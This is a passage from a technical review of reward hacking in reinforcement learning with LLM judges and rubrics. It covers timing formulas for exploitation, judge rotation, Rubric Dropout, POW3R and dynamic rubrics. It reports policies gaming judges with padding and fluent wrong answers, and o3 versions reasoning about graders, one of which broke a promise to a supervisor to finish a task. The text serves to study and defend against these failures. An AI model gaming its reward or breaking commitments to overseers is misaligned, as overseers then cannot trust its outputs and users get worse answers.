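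General accuracy scored 0.379 on the same scale, which means the more accurate judges tended to be the ones with exploited patterns. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, graded ordinary answers more accurately than the original (0.979 against 0.933). On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one run in three. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the worthless patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

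The 12 successes are not fully independent, because those runs started from only three fine-tuned policies. The planted patterns also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than any real data set would contain by accident. Lyu and colleagues addressed both problems with six further runs, each from its own starting policy. Each run had two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The policy wrote one pattern more often, while the judge accepted the other more readily. Exposure correctly identified which pattern was exploited first in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone identified the wrong pattern in four of them, and propensity alone did so in the other two.

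### When hacking starts, and on which prompts

Before a pattern counted as exploited in the main runs, it had collected between 234 and 804 rewards. If hacking takes a few hundred rewards to get going, the time it takes should fall in proportion to exposure, and it did. For the first pattern exploited in each of the 12 runs, the best fit was

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log x$$

where $t$ is the training step and the logarithms are natural. A pattern with an exposure of 2 should take off around step 138, and one with an exposure of 4 around step 67. Individual runs varied a good deal. The 90% range for a new prediction runs from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it, and the policies with only two planted patterns were consistently faster than the formula, at 62% to 73% of the predicted time.

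The lowest exposure of any pattern the policy exploited in the main runs was 1.92. On hard problems, the policy hacked in 12 of the 13 runs where the top pattern's exposure reached 1.92 and in none of the eight where it stayed lower. The 1.92 figure comes from runs of 300 steps, though, and longer runs would have given patterns with lower exposure more time to collect rewards.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the base policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took off. GRPO explains the difference, because it measures each response against its group. If the judge accepts one response out of eight, that response has an advantage of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each has an advantage of only about 0.5. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that gets through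 is often the only success in its group. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted exploit was worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. (The two sets also came from somewhat different sources, which could account for part of the contrast.)

A pattern gains ground on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. With an overall acceptance rate of $q$, the average advantage of a pattern is proportional to

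$$\frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all responses, so a pattern needed a false-positive rate above about 20% to spread. On easy problems, they accepted 61% to 67%, so the required rate was much higher.

### Blocking one pattern

A developer who discovers a loophole would close it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four of the hacked runs while automatically rejecting one pattern.

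In two runs, blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first did not prevent hacking, which still began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern. In the other two runs, blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most readily did not change which pattern the policy exploited, because the policy had been exploiting a different one all along.

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model exploited first in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. The fourth run supports the rule about average acceptance. The pattern predicted from exposure had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge was already accepting 26% of all responses, so each use brought almost no advantage and the pattern never spread.

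Retiring a compromised item removes everything an examinee gained by memorizing it. But losing its best shortcut set the policy back by at most 20 training steps, because it was already producing others. Rewriting a rubric to fix its worst criterion could delay reward hacking by a similarly short time if the judge has several loopholes with about the same exposure.

The order of exploitation can also change within a run. In six of the 46 runs, a second pattern spread after the first, and in every case the judge accepted it more often. Three of these second patterns had started with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first exploit appears in most of a group's responses, ordinary responses no longer set the average, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can gain. A pattern with low exposure at the start of training can therefore still be exploited later.

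Exposure can also grow without any hacking. Egashira and colleagues planted 51 different three-word phrases, one per run, that made their checker accept any answer. Rare phrases that tended to accompany correct work became more common as the policy improved, and the false rewards then held back its progress, while those that tended to accompany mistakes gradually disappeared and did no harm. This fits the wide range of onset times that Wang and colleagues found for the biases they planted in a rubric judge.

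### What rotation would do to exposure

Lyu and colleagues never changed a judge or its instructions during a run, so applying their results to rotation is an extrapolation. The arithmetic still shows what a rotation scheme has to achieve.

If a policy writes 256 responses per step, 2% of them contain a worthless pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time, exposure is $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.6$, or about 3.1 rewarded exploits per step. Suppose training instead rotates evenly through four variants of the rubric or judge, some of which accept the pattern 60% of the time while the rest always reject it. The last two columns apply the timing and advantage formulas, assuming every variant accepts 20% of responses overall.

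| Variants that accept the pattern | Rewarded exploits per step | Extrapolated start of hacking | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 3.1 | step 89 | +1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 2.3 | step 119 | +0.63 |
| 2 of 4 | 1.5 | step 181 | +0.25 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.8 | step 369 | −0.13 |

If all four variants accept the pattern, the policy collects rewards as fast under rotation as it would with a single rubric, even if the variants are worded very differently. If only one accepts it, exposure falls to about 0.8, well below the 1.92 at which exploitation appeared in the study. The negative advantage suggests that the pattern would then not spread, even in a long training run, because the three variants that reject it discourage it slightly more than the fourth encourages it.

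The speed of rotation also matters. If a variant that accepts the pattern stays in use for 100 steps, the policy's exposure is 3.1 for that whole time, which is long enough for hacking to begin. The averages in the table apply only if each variant's turn is much shorter than the 89 steps it would take to exploit it.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a similar contrast in a much simpler setting. They trained a model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's error rate constant. With GRPO, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all 64 shared one. When an answer is rewarded on one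 problem but rejected on many others, the rejections make the model less likely to give it on any problem, because all the problems share one set of parameters. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model.

This is only a rough parallel, because rotation spreads acceptance over time instead of over problems. In the tiny model, very large training steps also made even the unshared errors grow. Li and colleagues also compared two repairs that removed equally many of the checker's errors. Removing the shared wrong answer left the model 8 to 38 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones. For a rubric, this would mean concentrating on fixing the errors that recur across many prompts and variants.

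Egashira and colleagues came closer to testing rotation. They planted a trigger word that made the checker accept any answer, and the policy learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end. When the trigger worked every time, accuracy fell almost to zero. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger and learned arithmetic almost as fast as usual.

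That is encouraging for a rotation in which half the variants share a loophole, and better than one would expect from the table. One likely reason is that the policy could learn to solve about 90% of these sums, so solving them soon earned more reward than using a trigger that failed half the time. If the policy can rarely earn the reward by doing the task, an unreliable shortcut may still earn it more.

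They also alternated the faulty checker with a perfect one. Where the shortcut was compatible with correct work, using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to restore most of the lost progress. When the shortcut replaced correct work, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. That does no harm in arithmetic, but in an essay or a medical answer, a useless phrase is still padding even if the rest is good. Rubric training also has no perfect checker to rotate in.

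### Ordinary mistakes and the pace of hacking

Contentless answers are so rare that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them. But policies make ordinary mistakes constantly, so if a judge accepts those mistakes, their exposure is high from the first training step.

Wang studied this case in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026). Two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school word problems. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters received each problem and solution but no reference answer, so they had to decide whether the solution looked right. The study covered 12 policy-judge pairs, with two to four runs each.

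Every judge came to accept more wrong answers. Wang measured the depth of hacking as the rise in the false-positive rate, as a share of the largest rise possible:

$$h = \frac{f_t - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

Here $f_0$ is the rate before training and $f_t$ is the rate at step $t$. Between steps 101 and 150, the value ranged from 0.37 for the best judge to 0.99 for the worst. No pair's accuracy on new problems rose by more than four percentage points, and with the weakest judge the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one made no detectable gain, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges.

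The answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions that contained errors, with no telltale string that a filter could block. In one, the policy set up a sum correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Of 220 such answers that Wang examined, 127 had the wrong plan, 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity.

The study tested whether the speed and depth of hacking depend on the judge's own ability or on how far the judge is ahead of the policy. Hacking was clearly shallower when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69), and within each model family it was shallower with the larger judge. The evidence on speed suggests that the gap between judge and policy is not the explanation. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was ahead of the larger one, yet hacking reached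 a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps with the first pair and 90 with the second. But with only 12 pairs, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations, and it remains unclear what determines the speed.

How often mistakes are rewarded may be part of the answer. Multiplying Wang's 64 responses per step by the policy's initial error rate and the rate at which the judge initially accepted wrong answers gives 7 to 23 rewarded mistakes per step. At that rate, the 12 pairs had accumulated roughly 230 to 600 rewarded mistakes by the time $h$ reached 0.3. Lyu and colleagues' timing formula implies about 280 on the same basis. The two studies define the start of hacking differently and reward different kinds of flaw, so the agreement could be coincidence.

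Wang also had a judge from another family, Llama, regrade the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers learned against the smallest Qwen judge barely fooled the Llama judge. Those learned against the two larger ones raised its acceptance of wrong answers by 7% to 36% of the maximum possible increase, although some of the highest figures include correct answers that the scoring program had misread. Real judges seem to share some weaknesses, which would put a rotation somewhere between the top and bottom rows of the table above.

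### From small mathematics policies to larger models

Lyu and colleagues and Wang both used small policies, mathematics problems and judges that stayed fixed throughout each run. Rubric training could behave differently because a rubric gives partial credit for many criteria at once, so a response that uses an exploit would rarely be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Ordinary responses also trigger the common errors of rubric judges, such as accepting half of a compound requirement, from the start of training, without any rare pattern. In that respect, rubric training looks more like Wang's experiment than like training with planted patterns.

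Increasing model size alone may not remove the problem. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, the same planted errors again led to stalled progress or collapse. Larger models may also be able to hack the reward by guessing what the grader rewards.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Two of these versions reasoned explicitly about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to elicit such reasoning. OpenAI reported that this reasoning increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models.

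To check whether these beliefs affected behavior, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other's said that it rewards honesty. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version of the model from late in training, the copy trained on the task-completion documents broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

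A model that reasons about its grader could exploit a new criterion before earning any reward from it, if it correctly guesses what the criterion rewards. The comparison with testing assumes that exploitation needs repeated contact with the same criterion. In the small policies, it needed repeated rewards for the same kind of response, whichever problem or criterion they came from, and a model that reasons about its grader may need even less. Rewriting a rubric would make some of the model's guesses wrong, but not those that hold for almost any rubric judge, such as the guess that a longer answer will meet more criteria.

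## Scoring each step on a random part of the rubric

The simplest way to reduce a policy's contact with a criterion is to leave that criterion out of some training steps. Yang and colleagues tested this method, which they called *Rubric Dropout*. They kept the rubric and the judge unchanged but randomly removed some of the criteria from the reward at each step. This is the closest counterpart in model training to randomized item selection. The name comes from neuron dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

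### The mask

The method has one setting, the dropout rate $f$. For each prompt, the training program draws a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that drops about a share $f$ of the criteria but always keeps at least three. With $m_k = 1$ for a kept criterion and 0 for a dropped one, response $i$ earns

$$\tilde{R}_i = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_{k,i}}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The judge still marks every criterion in a single call, and the program ignores the marks for the dropped criteria. The method therefore requires as much judging as scoring on the full rubric.

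All 16 responses to a prompt share one mask, which changes at the next step because the program derives the random seed from the prompt's identifier and the step number. If each response had its own mask, the scores could not be compared fairly. Two identical responses that gave the dose of medicine but no warning signs could get full marks and zero, depending on which criteria each mask kept. An adaptive test can give examinees different questions because its items are calibrated, but rubric criteria are not, so competing responses must be scored on the same ones.

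The shared mask also makes the scaling of the score irrelevant. Let $c_i$ be the points that response $i$ earns on the kept criteria, and let $Z$ be whatever the program divides by: the kept weight, the full weight or simply 1. Every response in the group has the same $Z$, so the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor as the scores, and it cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{c_i/Z - \text{mean}(c/Z)}{\text{std}(c/Z)} = \frac{c_i - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

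The advantage thus depends only on which criteria the mask keeps.

In the example of the toddler's fever, Responses A and D each had an advantage of +0.90. Both got credit for the criterion on warning signs, but the judge gave D that credit by mistake. If a mask dropped the criterion, both advantages would fall to −0.93. (The actual method would leave a three-criterion rubric whole.) The mask is drawn at random, without regard to which criteria matter or which ones the judge misreads.

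### What the mask does to the advantage

To see what dropout does over many steps, let $\delta_{k,i}$ be response $i$'s mark on criterion $k$ minus the group's average mark on it. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and leaving out the scaling factor, the response's advantage under a mask is

$$u_i = \sum_k m_k w_k \delta_{k,i}$$

If the program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the mean and variance over all possible masks are

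$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_{k,i} \qquad \text{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_{k,i}^2$$

The mean is the full-rubric advantage multiplied by $1-f$, which is the same for every response. The variance depends on the squared contributions, so one large contribution adds more noise than several small ones with the same total.

Suppose one response meets a criterion of weight 1 that four of the 16 responses in its group meet. This puts it 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 above the group's average score. A response to another prompt meets six criteria of weight 1, each of which 14 of the 16 responses in its group meet, so it leads by 0.125 on each and by 0.75 in total. Suppose also that no other criteria separate the responses in either group. Dropping a random half of the criteria reduces both leads to 0.375 on average. But the first lead has a standard deviation of 0.375, since it is either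 0.75 or 0, while the second has a standard deviation of only 0.15.

Dropout adds noise, which slows learning. Yang and colleagues suggest that it slows shortcuts that rely on one criterion more than it slows broad improvement, but they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can widen the difference. In the first group, half of the draws drop the one useful criterion and leave all 16 responses tied, so half of the learning signal disappears. In the second, if the same two responses fail all six criteria, any mask that keeps at least one of the six gives the same advantages as the full rubric. The signal disappears only when the mask drops all six, which happens in 1 of 64 draws on average.

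Dropping criteria at random discourages hacking only if shortcuts satisfy few criteria and good work satisfies many. A template that satisfies six criteria on clarity and layout would withstand dropout as well as a better answer. A response that is ahead because it alone tells the parent when to call an ambulance would get a noisy signal, since it loses its lead whenever that criterion is dropped.

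Dropout also doesn't change what the full rubric rewards on average. In a test on 300 clinical cases, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that deleting the most important recommendation from an answer lowered an ordinary weighted rubric score by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Sampling criteria from such a rubric would, on average, penalize the deletion just as little. *RubricArmor* objects more generally that methods applied during training don't repair defects in the rubric itself. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria from dropout as a possible extension but did not test it.

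### Results at three model sizes

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and two sets of training rubrics, one medical (about 30 criteria per prompt) and one scientific (about 27). GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on either 1,000 prompts from the hard part of HealthBench or 368 from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. None of the evaluation prompts or criteria appeared in training.

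The table shows the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, with the highest score of each run in brackets.

| Run | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 (31.2) | 29.2 (30.9) | 30.1 (31.5) |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 (27.9) | 23.9 (28.0) | 26.2 (28.8) |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 (19.8) | 18.0 (20.1) | 16.3 (19.8) |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 (67.5) | 56.8 (69.4) | 57.4 (69.8) |
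| Science, 4B | 41.6 (63.2) | 47.0 (62.6) | 43.7 (63.4) |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 (50.3) | 36.8 (53.6) | 37.8 (52.3) |

Late in training, dropout raised the gold score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so a developer who could stop each run at its best point would gain little from it. A refreshed rubric might raise the peak or slow the decline that follows, and dropout's benefit was the slower decline, which is the less valuable of the two.

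The gold score still fell steeply with dropout. In science at 8B, it fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without it, so dropout prevented about a quarter of the loss. Late in training, the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected 29.5% of all criteria with dropout, compared with 37.3% without it.

The medical gains may be partly due to chance. The largest gain, 3.0 points at 4B, comes from the only dropout setting that Yang and colleagues ran twice. The second run scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout, so two runs with the same settings differed by more than any medical gain in the table. The science results are more convincing because both dropout rates helped at every size, and the two gains at 8B are about twice the difference between those two medical runs. But each science setting had only one run, and all the policies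 came from one model family.

In medicine at 8B, the late gold score was 28.2 with no dropout, 28.7 at 20% dropout, 29.2 at 30%, 28.5 at 40%, 30.1 at 50% and 27.7 at 60%. Yang and colleagues conclude that 30% to 50% works best. They think the score fell at 60% because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Extra noise can't explain the loss, because $f(1-f)$ is the same at 60% as at 40%, where the score was slightly higher than with no dropout. The 60% run also stopped early, so its average leaves out the last few evaluations, when scores tend to be lower, and the loss may be understated. But each rate was run only once and the differences are small, so the exact order of the rates means little.

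The gold judge could also be wrong. If it were always too strict or too lenient, its whole curve would shift, but only a particular bias against the style that training produced could make the curve fall while the training judge's score rose. The responses and the pass rates for different types of criteria suggest a real loss of content. Without dropout, late science responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit. With 50% dropout at 8B, the share of criteria that the gold judge passed rose from 41.9% to 55.9% for scientific comparisons and from 31.3% to 44.0% for attention to the patient's context, but only from 35.4% to 35.9% for medical communication.

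### The cost of a shorter rubric

Every 8B policy ended with a full-rubric score of about 95% to 98% on the training prompts, with no apparent loss from dropout. These scores are weak evidence that dropout is harmless, because they came from the judge that the policies had learned to exploit and were too close to the maximum to show much difference between policies.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, did find that random sampling hurt performance. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, on four sets of rubrics, including samples from the same medical and science collections. Scoring responses on a random half of the criteria lowered the average share of criteria met on new prompts by 2.3 points. They compared the checkpoints that did best on validation prompts, so the result includes the harm from a noisier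 reward but not any protection against a late decline. The two studies are compatible, because random sampling may slow early learning and still limit the damage from training too long.

Scoring on only part of a rubric adds considerable noise. Yazdani and colleagues also split rubrics into random halves and ranked the same responses by each half. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the average agreement was 0.27 in medicine and 0.22 in science. A testing program would not use two half-tests that produced such different rankings of test-takers. Training can tolerate more noise because errors partly average out over thousands of prompts.

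### Hacking before any prompt comes back

Rubric Dropout is meant to keep the policy from being trained on the same rubric twice. Even without it, no rubric would have repeated until about step 460, because the 600 steps cover the training prompts about 1.3 times. At 8B, the gold score peaked near step 240 in medicine and step 200 in science, so it began to decline before any prompt had repeated.

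Stock criteria, such as "well-organized", did recur, and so did the judge's habits. This is further evidence that exploitation doesn't need repeated contact with the same rubric. It also means that, during the first pass, redrawing the mask at every step was equivalent to giving each prompt a fixed, shorter rubric. Yang and colleagues did not compare dropout with a fixed random half of each rubric, so it is unknown how much of the benefit comes from changing the criteria.

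If a shortcut earns its reward through one criterion, dropping that criterion half the time halves the number of rewarded exploits per step. Hacking should then take about twice as long to start, according to the timing formula of Lyu and colleagues. Yet all three science runs at 8B peaked near step 200. The formula comes from a different kind of task, and a peak is not quite the same as the start of hacking. Still, the unchanged peak would make sense if much of the wrong credit came from systematic judging errors that affect every criterion, since any mask leaves the policy many other criteria to exploit.

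The policies with 50% dropout kept their lead when Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes. They also had somewhat higher gold scores at points where both policies had the same share of wrongly accepted criteria, by 0.2 to 2.5 points in medicine and by an average of 1.6 points in science. This suggests that dropout does more than delay the same decline, although the comparison again has only one run per setting.

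### Requirements that appear more than once

Dropping a criterion has little effect if another one asks for the same thing. One medical rubric in the study, on a common elbow injury in small children, has 16 criteria, and three of them ask in different words for the age after which the injury becomes rare. If a requirement appears in $r$ criteria and each has an independent chance $f$ of being dropped, the requirement disappears from the reward with probability

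$$f^r$$

At a 50% dropout rate, a requirement stated in one criterion disappears half the time, but one repeated in three criteria disappears only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria that repeat a requirement and drops or keeps them together, so the requirement disappears with probability $f$, the dropout rate.

Yang and colleagues formed the groups before training by comparing the wording of the criteria with a text-similarity model. They split any group that covered too much of the rubric, then dropped whole groups until they had removed about half of its total weight. Results from Yazdani and colleagues give some support to grouping by wording. Among the pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, 18.5% received more closely related verdicts than the responses' overall quality would explain, compared with 11.2% expected by chance. This link is weak, so grouping by wording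 will combine many criteria that are not duplicates and miss others that are.

The overlap weakens ordinary dropout. On a sample of eight science prompts, masking half of the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward. Yang and colleagues estimate that dropping blocks would raise this to about 30%.

In training, Block Dropout had a higher late gold score than independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest difference was again in medicine at 4B, where independent dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs. Averaged over both pairs, Block Dropout leads by about 0.9 points. Each of the other five comparisons has only one run per method.

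A test bank has the same problem if it contains near-duplicate items. Suppose it holds four versions of one problem, each with the usual maximum exposure rate of 20%. If the program selects them independently, 59% of examinees will see at least one version. The exposure limit therefore has to apply to the whole family of items, as it did to whole reading passages in the law school simulation. Testing programs can at least track how many people have seen each version, whereas a policy can learn a shortcut from one criterion and use it on another that no similarity measure has linked to it.

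### Giving informative criteria more weight

Dropout spreads the reward over more criteria by chance, whereas *POW3R* concentrates it by giving more weight to criteria on which the responses differ. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced POW3R in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* after finding that, for about half the criteria in their rubrics, either all of an untrained policy's responses met the criterion or none did. Such criteria contribute nothing to the advantage.

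The method multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor based on the standard deviation of its marks. The factors stay between 0.67 and 1.5, and each category of criteria, such as truthfulness or style, keeps the same total weight. If a category has only two criteria, with equal weights, and half the responses meet the first while 95% meet the second, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.22. The target factors are then 1.20 and 0.80, so the first criterion would count about one and a half times as much as the second.

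Yang and colleagues tried a version of POW3R on the medical rubrics with an 8B model. Its late gold score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for training with no intervention, and it scored lower at every checkpoint they compared. Its peak gold score was about the same (31.0 against 31.2), and it had the highest share of wrongly accepted criteria in that comparison, at 42.2%. They suggest that reweighting put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

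Their version differed from the original in two important ways. The medical rubrics had no category labels, so weight could move freely between, for example, substance and style. Their version also applied new factors immediately, whereas the original starts every factor at 1, updates only after a full pass through the prompts, and then moves a fifth of the way to the target. Over 1.3 passes, the original would have reweighted nothing in the first pass and changed no factor by more than about 10% in the second. The result, from a single run, is therefore evidence against fast, unrestricted reweighting but little evidence about POW3R as published.

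The original did better in its own tests. Tyagi and colleagues report that on hard HealthBench prompts, Qwen3-8B averaged 31.5 over three runs with POW3R and 29.9 with fixed weights. Balancing the categories alone raised the score to 30.7, which is half of that gain. However, the training judge and the evaluation judge were both small GPT-5.4 models, so the evaluation could have missed errors the two shared. Tyagi and colleagues also warn that a consistent bias in the judge would affect where the method puts its weight.

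Yazdani and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. With their stronger judge, POW3R met 0.9 percentage points more of the criteria than ordinary GRPO. They also corrupted verdicts on 30% of the criteria and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from correct verdicts. With no corruption, POW3R and fixed weights were within half a point of each other. At the middle level of corruption, the match in medicine was 44.1% for POW3R and 47.7% for fixed weights, and POW3R also did worse on the other three data sets. This is probably because random errors push a criterion's pass rate toward 50%, where marks vary most, so POW3R gives an unreliable criterion extra weight.

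Adaptive tests that always choose the most informative item have a similar weakness. They overuse highly discriminating items, which do the most damage once they leak, so a-stratified selection saves those items for late in the test. POW3R's measure is also cruder than discrimination in testing, because it reflects only differences in the marks, not whether better responses got higher marks. A criterion that the judge marked by tossing a coin would have no discrimination but would get the largest possible boost.

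Yazdani and colleagues adapted the testing rule itself. Their system estimates each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its wording and the judge's verdicts, then has the judge mark only the criteria that should reveal most about the current responses. With half the criteria, and with rewards based on estimated quality instead of rubric points, it came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO on the full rubric, while ordinary GRPO on a random half lost 2.3. Choosing the most informative criteria improves precision but uses the criteria less evenly, a trade-off that testing programs also face with their item banks. The study measured how much judging the selection saves, but did not test whether a policy would exploit the chosen criteria sooner because training used them more often.

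## Rewriting the rubric during training

Dropout can only hide criteria that are already in the rubric. If no criterion covers padding, no random mask will penalize it. Several newer methods write new criteria while the policy trains. Researchers usually call them all *dynamic rubrics*, but the name covers four operations that do different things:

- *Rewording* keeps a requirement and changes its description, which helps if the old wording misled the judge.
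- *Patching* adds a criterion against an exploit that has appeared in the policy's responses.
- *Replacement* swaps criteria that no longer tell responses apart for ones that do, whether or not the policy has exploited the old ones.
- *Co-training* trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the policy.

Meta Policy Optimization (April 2025) was an early related method in which a second model monitored training and revised the judge's prompt as the policy changed.

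Most published methods combine several of these operations, so it is hard to tell which one raised the score. The gain may not depend on changing the rubric during training. If a strong model writes better criteria halfway through, those criteria might have worked just as well from the first step. This matters for the comparison with testing, where replacing a leaked item helps even if the new item is no better than the old one was before it leaked.

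### New criteria from pairs of responses

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started with human-written rubrics, which averaged about 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for scientific ones. Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds to the rubric of every prompt at every step:

1. The current policy writes responses, and so does a control model, which is either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step.
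2. A language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of responses, one from each source, and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. Its instructions tell it to look for reward hacking and to base every criterion on one of the two responses.
3. A further call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and the training program updates the policy.

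In the published algorithm, the new criteria last for only one step. The next time the prompt comes up, the method starts again from the human-written rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on the general and scientific prompts. The table compares OnlineRubrics with the previous-step control to three alternatives. The rubric scores are for new prompts and use only human-written criteria. The last three columns show win rates on public benchmarks for the model trained on general prompts.

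| Criteria used in training | General score | Science score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus one fixed set for all prompts | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

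The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 when adjusted for length. The fixed set of general criteria did almost as well on that measure.

The third row helps separate the effect of better criteria from the effect of changing them during training. o3-mini wrote these criteria from single responses by the untrained policy, so they could not reflect anything the policy learned later. They still produced most of the gain in rubric scores (1.9 of 2.2 points on general prompts and 1.7 of 2.3 on scientific ones). They helped little or not at all on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, so comparing pairs seems to add something. But OnlineRubrics also uses responses from the current policy, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of comparing pairs.

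Most of the new criteria also did not address reward hacking. When Rezaei and colleagues grouped them by theme, the group on overall quality and gaming the rubric covered only 7.7% of samples. Other common themes were practicality, clear organization and evidence for claims.

They also offer a mathematical argument for the method. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric, and the judge makes no mistakes. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ be the gradients, the directions in which training would move the policy under the true reward and under the rubric. Then

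$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_{\text{missing}} \rVert_1$$

The first factor on the right depends only on the policy $\pi_\theta$, and the second is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit on the error. But adding it before training would lower the limit just as much, so this is an argument for more complete rubrics, not for rewriting them during training.

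### Dropping criteria that every response passes

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long, cited answers. Before training, a language model uses search results to write criteria for most prompts, and these remain in use throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the responses to a prompt, along with the documents found by the model being trained, and proposes more criteria. Some reward useful information that the model has discovered, and others penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise.

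The training program then discards any added criterion on which all the responses got the same mark, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their marks, and keeps a fixed number from the top. Like POW3R, this ranking favors criteria that the judge marks almost at random.

Discarding a criterion that every response passes leaves the current update unchanged and makes room for a more informative criterion, but it can also remove a safeguard. If a penalty for copying works so well that no response copies, every response will get the same mark and the program will discard the penalty. If copying returns, none of the added criteria will discourage it until GPT-4.1 detects it again. The program will also discard a criterion that every response satisfies with the same trick, which leaves the trick in place.

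Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, with gains of 6.4 to 16.0 points on individual benchmarks. These gains reflect the whole training process, not just the evolving rubrics, because the baseline is the model before reinforcement learning and training also rewarded correct formatting, searching and good citations.

### Training the rubric writer

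Two papers with nearly identical names train a rubric writer together with the policy. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave one base model two small sets of trainable weights, one for answering and one for writing rubrics. For each medical question, the policy writes four answers and the rubric writer produces four rubrics of 9 to 11 criteria. The judge scores every answer on every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics.

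The rubric writer has its own reward, with four equally weighted parts: how widely its rubric spreads the answers' scores, how varied the criteria are, how closely they resemble those in a physician-written rubric, and how much the policy's answers improve after the policy revises them using the new rubric. The physicians' rubric measures that improvement.

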